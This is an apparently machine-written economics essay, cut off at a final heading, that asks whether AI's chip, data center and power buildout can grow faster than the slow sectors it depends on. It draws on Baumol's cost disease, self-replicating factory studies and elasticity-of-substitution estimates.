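# Can AI's Chip, Data Center and Energy Buildout Outgrow the Slow Parts of the Economy?

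## The production loop and the slow sectors it relies on

Artificial intelligence runs on specialized chips, and companies are very quickly building the factories that make them, the data centers that house them and the power plants that supply them. In July 2026 AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts of electricity, about as much as New York state, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of studies from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth. AI has also begun to do some of the engineering behind the next chips. This could create a production loop, in which AI, chips, data centers and power plants help to produce more of one another.

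The loop also depends on activities that AI has so far barely changed. An inspector has to approve a building, electricians have to wire it, and a utility has to agree to connect it. Here, a slow sector means an activity that the loop needs but whose output or speed rises little when AI improves.

### From quartz to a powered rack

Nvidia's Blackwell generation now accounts for most new spending on AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A Blackwell chip begins as quartz. A furnace removes the oxygen to leave silicon, and refiners purify the silicon until only about one atom in a billion is an impurity. A wafer maker then grows it into a single crystal and saws the crystal into discs 30 centimeters across. Copper for the wiring and small amounts of many other metals and gases come through separate supply chains.

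A chip factory, or fab, then prints circuits on the wafer layer by layer, which takes months. Nvidia and most of its rivals use fabs owned by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Prickett Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If they took over all of its production, its AI revenue could roughly triple at today's prices before it needed more fabs. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because many of its older production lines cannot make such chips.

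Other factories make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat HBM as the current bottleneck for AI hardware, the input that limits total output even when all others are plentiful. A packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base, so close together that signals between them travel only millimeters.

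Server makers put 72 of the finished chips into one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled NVL72 racks, which draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. The rack can't run without a building, a cooling system, transformers, switchgear and a supply of power, and most of the slow sectors supply these things. A missing transformer leaves the rack idle, just as missing memory would have stopped its production.

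### Where AI feeds back into the loop

AI research is the part of the production loop where AI already does a lot of work. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves) at the prices outside customers pay, and found that it has recently been doubling roughly every month. This measures how much AI the researchers use, and their research may be speeding up by far less. Still, a better algorithm gets more work out of chips that already have a building and power, so gains from research need almost nothing from the slow sectors.

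Today's chips are also used to design their successors. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) describes Nvidia using its new Vera processor for simulation and verification work on later processors, including one named Rosa. In Nvidia's early tests, Vera had 1.5 times the performance of a competing AMD system on two design programs. Cadence and Synopsys, which supply those programs, are adding AI agents to their tools. But faster verification shortens one stage of a process that can take years, and Rosa is due in 2028.

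Money is also part of the loop, since customers pay for AI work and AI companies spend the proceeds on more computing. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers would reach about $1 trillion in annualized revenue by the end of 2027 if their recent fivefold yearly growth continued. For now, lenders and investors have to fund part of the spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

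AI does only some of the work in chip manufacturing. Fabs use machine learning to spot defects and tune equipment, but people still install and repair the machines. AI that plans, equips and runs a whole new fab is only a proposal. AI in construction and power supply is also mostly at the proposal stage. Software can draft a permit application or lay out a substation, but the council still has to vote on the application, and robots cannot yet wire data centers without electricians at anything near the necessary scale.

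The links that already work mostly produce information (code, designs, test results), while the proposed links require moving physical materials or getting someone's consent. Closure, the share of the loop's inputs by value that the loop itself produces, is therefore still low.

Even so, the supply of AI labor could soon be enormous. Li and Bye took projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027, calculated how many top-end Nvidia chips that memory could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running around the clock, agents built on today's most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure is 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But the agents work only at computers, so they can't do physical jobs such as pulling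 cable, and the quality of their work varies.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol described what happens when one part of an economy becomes more productive and another does not, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in his day, yet the musicians' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere or they will leave for other jobs. So concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and they can take a growing share of spending.

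A small example shows what it could do to the loop. In a hypothetical economy of 100 equally paid workers, 50 start out in computing and 50 in electrical installation. Each worker can make one unit of either in a year, so the economy produces 50 units of each. If productivity in computing then rises tenfold while installation stays as it was, a unit of installation goes from costing the same as a unit of computing to costing ten times as much, whatever buyers do.

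The quantities depend on the buyers. Suppose every unit of computing needs exactly one unit of installation. The economy then has to make the same amount, *x*, of both, and the workforce sets the limit:

*x* + *x*/10 = 100, so *x* ≈ 91.

After a tenfold improvement in computing, about 91 people now install and 9 make computing, and installation accounts for 91% of spending. Output of both products has risen by only 82%, and even infinitely productive computing could at most double its original level.

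Suppose instead that buyers keep spending half their money on each product. Each sector keeps its 50 workers, installation stays at 50 units, and computing rises from 50 units to 500. The cost disease is as bad as before, because installation again becomes ten times as expensive relative to computing, but the fast sector has far outgrown the slow one. The two cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative price changes.

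Gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of the loop's speed for a related reason. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of every sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If the loop accounts for 1% of spending and doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%, GDP grows by about 3%, with the loop contributing only one percentage point. If the price of the loop's output halves in the same year, its share of spending stays near 1%, and the next doubling also adds only about one point. Slow GDP growth is therefore compatible with either a very fast loop or a slow one, as when every unit of computing needs its own unit of installation. Counts of chips, megawatts and finished sites are better measures of the loop's growth.

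### Cost, delay and fixed quantity

An input can hold growth back by costing more, by taking a long time, or by existing in a fixed quantity. People loosely call all three "bottlenecks", but some limit growth far more than others.

Higher cost is usually the mildest effect of relying on a slow sector. Suppose electricians' pay makes up 5% of a project's cost and then triples. The project becomes 10% more expensive, so the same budget builds about 9% less. An industry that grows 2.5-fold a year would make up that difference in about five weeks. A second tripling would raise the project's cost by another 27%, because pay would already be almost 14% of the total.

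The effect of lead time, which is the time from ordering or applying for an input to being able to use it, is harder to judge. A two-year lead time does not by itself lower the growth rate. If builders order 2.5 times as many transformers each year as the year before, deliveries grow at the same rate, two years later. Lead times slow growth when each round of growth has to wait for the one before, for example because the next data center depends on revenue from the last one or on robots that the last one helped to design. If each round doubles capacity, capacity grows by 41% a year when a round takes two years and by 100% when it takes one.

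An input in fixed supply is the hardest limit, because no price will bring more of it. Growth then has to come from using less of it per unit of output. For example, a site's grid connection might leave 70 megawatts for chips. According to chip ratings in an Epoch AI database, that is enough to run 175,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips or 100,000 of the later H100s, and the H100s together do about 80% more computing. To keep growing under the same cap after switching to H100s, the owner would need further efficiency gains.

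The way an input limits the loop can also change over time. The supply of HBM is nearly fixed this quarter because existing factories can make only so much. Over a few years, the limit becomes the time memory makers need to build new factories, and after that it is mostly cost. A claim that an input limits the loop therefore means little unless it specifies a time period.

### Two senses of "independent"

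For how fast the buildout can go, the loop is independent of the slow sectors in the sense that matters if it can keep using slow inputs while growing faster than they do. A stronger kind of independence would mean needing none of the slow sectors' output, including permits, electricians and mines with human crews. The loop plainly doesn't have that today.

The growth of computing equals the growth of the slow input multiplied by the growth in computing per unit of that input, so computing can outgrow the input only if each unit supports more computing over time. If new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and electricians' working hours grow by 5%, each hour has to bring 2.5/1.05, or about 2.4, times as much computing into service as it did the year before. Better chips can supply part of that increase, and faster building methods may supply some more. In the one-for-one economy above,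 computing per unit of input is fixed, so computing can never outgrow installation.

The question is then how much faster the loop could grow than its slow inputs, and for how long. The duration matters even if a fixed input eventually ends the growth, because five years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply annual additions of computing by almost a hundred.

### Scale and pace in 2026

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI computing, which differ because they measure different things. In October 2026 it estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about sixfold. Growth has shown some signs of slowing further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a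 lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter that ended in July.

Chip sales are a flow, and the world's stock of chips can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that total available capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A November analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest year's growth at 2.6-fold. When a flow grows steadily, the stock's growth rate approaches the flow's, so this slowdown is about what one would expect as the surge of 2023 recedes.

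The November analysis is mainly about the capacity to run agents. An agent keeps a long working history in memory, and the model behind it often spans many chips, so raw arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can serve. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold in a year on that index, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. This may be the most relevant of the growth rates for the loop, because agents would do the designing and research, and because the gap between 2.6 and 4.6 came from better hardware, which needs no additional electricians.

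The largest sites show how much computing power a company can gather in one place. This is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, and the current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size sooner, the record's growth will by then have slowed to doubling about once a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60-odd large sites Epoch AI tracks have about 12 million H100-equivalents in total, only 27% of the AI computing power in service worldwide. That implies a world total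 of around 44 million, of which Colossus 2 has about 3%.

Better chips supply part of this growth, and the rest requires more physical equipment. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so spending on chips must have grown by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year (2.5 divided by 1.49). At OpenAI the physical share was larger. The company tripled its data center power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing capacity grew around fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better chips account for the difference, but the growth in power required new buildings, equipment and electricity supply.

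A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each quarter will be almost seven times as large when such a site opens as when construction began.

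## The case that the loop can supply most of its own growth

The boldest forecasts for the buildout assume that AI will become as useful in physical work as it already is in writing code. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how robots and factories might then build more and better robots and factories, and how each round of growth could be faster than the last. Davidson and Hadshar, who work at the research organization Forethought, present the paper as a rough note with tentative numbers.

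They expect this industrial explosion to begin after AI has taken over much of AI research, and to move more slowly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and a complex factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train. Millions of copies of a new AI model can start work as soon as it is trained, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in the millions.

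### Directing workers, then replacing them

At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct it. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each of them in real time, improve the factory's methods and coordinate large projects. None of this needs better robots, so it could spread fairly quickly wherever workers and regulators accepted it.

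Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Studies of workers within a firm find that the very best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so bringing average workers up to that level would roughly double output. Bringing average firms up to the level of the best would triple it. Another doubling would come from office workers moving to manual jobs after AI took over their old ones. These factors may overlap, since good firms are partly good because of their workers. The gain would also come only once. If each new data center needed as much work as before, an industry growing 2.5-fold a year would use up a tenfold gain in about two and a half years.

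After that, growth would need robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe a network of factories that make parts for machines, which make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole can reproduce everything in it. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoid, because today's equipment fits human bodies. Eventually the machines might shrink toward the atomic scale, since small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, as bacteria do. Shrinking them that far is by far the most speculative step, and the case for fast growth in the next decade doesn't depend on it.

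### How long the first doubling might take

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much faster robots could multiply if they built one another, assuming today's physical technology plus AI that is cheap and controls a robot as well as a person controls their body.

One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper misprints both figures as billions). If all of that output had been new factories and machines, manufacturers could have built a second stock of equal value in about two years. The calculation ignores labor, which makes up very roughly half of the cost, but automated factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar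 think that better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time two- to fourfold, to a year or less.

This probably overstates the loop's speed. A bakery's output counts toward the $2.6 trillion, but a bakery can't make machine tools. Factories also depend on mines and power plants, which would have to double too and typically need more capital per dollar of output.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and as well as a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is for robots built in existing factory space. Doubling the number of robots would require new factories, and building them very quickly would be expensive. Cheaper AI labor would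 offset some of the added expense, and Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year or less. They put less weight on this method, with good reason. A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while human wages set the price of labor, and millions of robots would push that price down.

The paper's main text gives the time for the first doubling as "on the order of a year", but the estimate at the end of an appendix is "a few years". The slower figure has better historical support, since sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars at times doubled about every two years.

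### Wear and obsolescence

Neither method deducts wear, although a loop has to replace what breaks before it can grow. If the loop makes new capital worth a share *p* of its stock each year and loses a share *d*, the stock grows at the rate *p* − *d*. American manufacturing's ratio of output to capital is close to a half. With *p* at 50% and *d* at 10%, the growth rate is 40% a year, and the doubling time is

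ln 2 / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.693 / 0.4 ≈ 1.7 years.

This assumes that every new machine starts producing immediately. If new machines sat idle until the end of the year, the stock would grow by exactly 40% each year and take 2.1 years to double.

Faster losses slow the loop more than proportionally, because it grows only by the output left after replacing what was lost. If the stock loses 20% a year, it doubles in 2.3 years. At 30% doubling takes 3.5 years, and at 40% almost seven. At 50% all the output goes to replacements and growth stops.

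Chips could push the losses well above 10%. The computing that a dollar buys has been rising about 49% a year, so after a year a new chip offers the same performance for two-thirds of the price, and the old one has lost about a third of its value. A stock made up entirely of such chips would take four years to double. If half of the stock were chips and the other half were longer-lived capital that lost 10% a year, doubling would take 2.4 years.

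However, those figures measure the stock by its market value, and an outdated chip still does as many calculations as it did when it was new. The price drop that makes it obsolete also lets its owner buy more computing per dollar. Obsolescence reduces the loop's computing only when owners remove working chips, for instance to free up scarce electricity for newer ones. So it slows the loop more when power is scarce than when money is.

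### Why growth might speed up

If technology didn't change, the loop would keep the same doubling time until it reached a limit. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast.

They collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. These range from 0.2 doublings for computer chips, a famous outlier, to 10 in some chemical and energy industries, with about 3 for the economy as a whole. They expect between 1 and 5 for robots.

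Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the total never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. Physical limits would end the process before then. If the first doubling takes two years and the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, the total never exceeds 20 years.

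The paper uses biology to estimate the shortest possible doubling time. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so the paper puts the limit at days or weeks. It also calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as have been made so far, which leaves plenty of room for learning through further production.

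The early part of this argument is much stronger than the late part. Costs have fallen as production grew in many industries, but usually over years or decades, and some of that learning may have depended on the passage of time. Extrapolating the most optimistic learning rate over a billionfold increase gives a doubling time of less than a second. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold back all the rest.

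### Closure

All of these calculations treat the loop as if it could make whatever it needs. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked on an extreme version of that idea. He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts that follows instructions on a tape, picks out the parts it needs, builds a copy of itself and then copies the tape. Such a machine involves no paradox, but it relies on parts that have already been made.

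NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, addressed the harder problem of a factory on the Moon that would have to make its own parts. The report examined whether the factory could supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needed, and called this the problem of closure.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the design in more detail. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unpack itself. Some of its robots would dig up soil, and the factory would extract useful elements, make them into parts and use the parts to expand itself under a growing roof of solar cells. The seed would produce 100 tons of its own components a year. If each copy had to be complete before it could start producing, the paper's formula gives a yearly output of about 51,000 tons after ten years, including a year for setup. If each machine started work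 as soon as it was ready, yearly output would reach about a million tons. But Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year copying time as a trial value, so the design is poor evidence that a real factory could copy itself that fast.

They also give a simple test of whether closure is possible. Making a part requires tools, which contain parts of their own, and these join the list of parts to be made. The list eventually ends if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part, and otherwise it never does. The world economy passes this test, since people and machines somewhere make every machine in it. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

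Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that a factory might make 90% to 96% of what it needed, measured by mass. Earth would supply the remaining "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. The factory's share by value would be lower, because microchips cost far more per kilogram than girders. The AI loop is in almost the opposite position, since it already makes the microchips but has to buy the concrete, the electricians' time and the land.

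In the 1930s, von Neumann also published a model of a whole economy that produces its own inputs. If a year's production turns 100 machine tools and 100 motors into 150 tools and 120 motors, the two stocks can grow together by only 20%, and the surplus tools are of no use. The economy can grow faster by moving effort from tools to motors until both grow at the same rate. Von Neumann proved that, under certain conditions, such an economy has a maximum rate of balanced growth, which depends only on its methods of production. He assumed that land and other natural resources never run short, and that more workers are always available as long as the economy produces enough for them to live on. Robots would make the assumption about workers more realistic.

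### Buying what the loop can't make

*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a study of lunar factories, treats nearly 100% closure in matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement, because any part a factory on the Moon can't make has to come from Earth. A loop on Earth can instead trade for what it lacks.

The loop above has a stock worth 100 and yearly output worth 50. If it can make only 70% of the value of its new capital, it has to buy the other 30%. It keeps 35 of its output, sells the other 15 to outside customers as computing, and spends the money on wiring work, copper and other things it can't make. It still ends up with 50 of new capital, loses 10 to wear, and grows 40% a year. As long as prices don't change, having to buy some of its capital doesn't slow its growth.

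Prices would probably change, because a loop that doubles every 1.7 years has to buy twice as many inputs with each doubling unless it can be made to use fewer. The table shows the same loop's doubling time if those inputs become more expensive and it can't use fewer of them.

| Price of bought inputs | Loop makes 70% of its new capital | Loop makes 95% of its new capital |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
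| Doubled | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Ten times as high | 20 years | 2.8 years |

The loop can absorb a tenfold price rise at 95% closure, but the same rise nearly stops it at 70%. So AI that could do more kinds of physical work would help even if it never made the loop fully self-sufficient. The table assumes that someone will sell more of the input at the higher price and that customers will keep wanting more computing.

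### Getting more from the same chips

The loop can also grow through better software, which needs almost nothing from the slow sectors. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models' test results with the compute used to train them and found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. That is modest by current standards, since Colossus 2 would perform 10^26 operations in about two days if all of it could work on one training run at 40% of its rated speed.

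Some of the progress comes after a model finishes its basic training in predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) picks out three older models from Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can add abilities without improving text prediction. It also uses computing power, but it can run on chips a company already has.

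These gains could lead to further gains, because AI researchers would improve the algorithms, and better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the outcome depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration dies out.

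In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to think so is that a second identical factory can make as much as the first, while a second team of researchers may find the same ideas as the first.

### Research needs compute too

The main objection to the software route is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests run on chips. If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. Kaplan's figure doesn't resolve this objection, because it counts only the compute that trained the released models, not the experiments behind them. Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

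Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned the objection into a model. They write the speed at which algorithms improve as

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

where *A* is the quality of today's algorithms, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labor, human or AI. The constant θ sets the overall scale, φ captures how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The function *F* combines compute and labor, and the result depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between them.

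If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI labor can make up for a fixed supply of chips, for example by designing better experiments. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If the elasticity is below 1, compute caps *F* however many AI researchers there are, and explosive growth requires φ alone to exceed 1. But if φ did exceed 1, human researchers could have set off explosive growth without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

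Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the labs shifted toward it so strongly that the estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labor and compute replace each other easily. But models were growing too, and researchers may learn little about a huge model from an experiment on a tiny one. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the latest models, they found that experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers and still took a growing share of spending, much as in Baumol's cost disease. The estimate fell to about zero, which would make an explosion driven by software alone very unlikely.

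The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and the labs don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on those experiments badly wrong.

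More recently, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR credited AI with 80% of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share below half. This is an inference about what Anthropic had reason to do, and outsiders can't easily check it. METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

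A subtler form of the objection is that some algorithms deliver their full benefit only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments it was about 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced. With a hundred times more computing power it was 28 times as efficient, and an extrapolation to the scale at which researchers introduced it gives 91 times. If past software gains depended on growing computing power, future gains would shrink once computing power stopped growing.

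A small-scale experiment is consistent with this. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Combined, these gains slightly less than doubled efficiency each year, far below Epoch AI's sixfold figure. Scale may explain part of the difference, but so may Patel and Han's easier tests and their lack of access to non-public methods.

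Davidson accepts that the effect exists but thinks it is small, because labs probably compare their new algorithms with ones from a few months or a year earlier, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In an invented example, training compute triples in a year, and the new algorithms appear to be about 3 times as efficient but are 2.5 times as efficient when tested with the old amount of compute. Davidson is guessing how the labs measure progress, and asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question.

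A middle position is that a fixed supply of chips slows software progress without capping it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same chips, ten times as much labor makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup takes about 66 times as much labor. If compute also grows tenfold, ten times as much labor is enough for a tenfold speedup, but the extra chips need buildings and electricity.

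## The case that the slowest inputs set the pace

Tadepalli's formula has no ceiling, because enough extra research labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. Many economists doubt that production in general works this way. They expect a few bottlenecks, which they call weak links, to set the pace of growth.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, and better engines or computers would not have saved it.

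### Why a few slow tasks could hold back the rest

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) starts from the premise that making almost anything takes many tasks, and that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In a data center, for example, extra chips can't replace missing wiring.

Another premise is that some tasks improve far faster than others. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers of 2016 were more than 100 billion times as fast as a British codebreaking machine of 1943. Power plants became only modestly more efficient over the same period. Physics limits how much heat an engine can turn into useful work (Carnot's theorem), and greater intelligence won't change that limit.

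The last premise is that AI can neither take over the slow tasks nor speed them up much. If all three premises hold, the result is Baumol's cost disease, and growth depends more and more on tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve".

Even if a superintelligent AI were infinitely productive at most tasks, the other tasks would still limit output. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and end up doing almost all of them. Yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

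The same reasoning applies to research. If some steps always need people, automating the rest speeds up discovery only until the number of researchers becomes the limit. Ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. AI would improve the search for those that remain, but it wouldn't add new easy ones.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, looked for weak links in American economic history by asking what would have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. If the AI loop works like the wider economy, better chips alone won't sustain its growth for long, and machines will have to take over more of the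 slow work.

The 87% figure is less certain than it looks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to label long lists of tasks decade by decade to find out when machines had taken over each one. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

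### A ceiling that depends on one number

Economists often describe weak links with a constant-elasticity production function. For one fast input and one slow input, it is

*Y* = [(1 − *a*) × *F*^ρ + *a* × *S*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is output, *F* is the quantity of the fast input and *S* is the quantity of the slow one, all measured relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. The slow input's initial share of total cost is *a*. σ is the elasticity of substitution, assumed to be constant for all quantities of the two inputs. The exponent ρ depends only on σ and is negative whenever σ is below 1.

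Suppose the slow input starts at 10% of cost and never grows, while the fast input grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, *F*^ρ shrinks toward zero and the fast input drops out of the equation. Output approaches a ceiling of

(1/*a*)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

An elasticity of 0.5 gives an exponent of 1 and a ceiling of 10 times the starting output. The table also shows output after the fast input has grown a hundredfold, which takes about five years at the recent growth rate of AI chip sales.

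| Elasticity | Output after the fast input grows 100-fold | Slow input's cost share by then | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | Almost 100% | 1.8-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | Almost 100% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 9.2-fold | 92% | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 46-fold | 26% | 10,000-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the number of chips raises output 1.6-fold, but even unlimited chips can't double output. At 0.8, the ceiling on output is so high that it hardly matters for the next decade. At 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

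The ceiling rises in proportion if the slow input grows or if builders use it more efficiently. For example, a design that halves the electrician hours needed per megawatt doubles every ceiling in the table.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and with an elasticity of 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. At the same elasticity, doing this for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50%. The gain would be less than 20% with their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but GDP would more than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

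### What economists know about the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily businesses replace labor with capital. Gechert and colleagues survey such studies and argue for a mean of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because the elasticity in their model measures only how well more of one task makes up for less of another. In the studies, labor can look easier to replace than that because a business can also shift some tasks from people to machines when wages rise.

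In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution in the American economy from a different survey and apply it directly to tasks. If a fixed input has a 10% cost share, the ceiling on output is anywhere from 6.6 times to almost 5 million times its starting level, so the published estimates barely narrow down the answer.

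Computers provide some indirect evidence. Their share of income in the American private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. A low elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs would produce this pattern. The data come from 2024 or earlier, so they miss most of the current buildout. They also show that rapid growth in computing didn't bring similarly rapid growth to the rest of the economy, but not that anything held computing back, since chips kept improving and multiplying for half a century.

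Neither paper states an adjustment period for its estimates of capital–labor substitution, although the length of that period matters a great deal. A nearly finished data center that lacks a transformer can't use extra chips instead, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to zero. Over several years, though, its owner could choose more efficient chips, a different electrical design or a site where power is easier to get.

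There are other reasons to doubt that an elasticity for the whole economy applies to a data center or a chip factory. The estimates are for substitution between capital and labor, but transformers and chips are both capital, and a permit is neither. Some of the substitution in an economy also comes from customers switching to products that need less of a scarce input, which can't happen within a single building project. Finally, ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply chip sales almost 10,000 times, a far larger change than the shifts in wages and equipment prices behind the estimates, and the elasticity may not stay constant over such a range.

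Neither paper estimates an elasticity for data centers or chip factories. The closest figures from inside the AI industry are Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates for research computing and researchers.

### Institutions that don't respond to price

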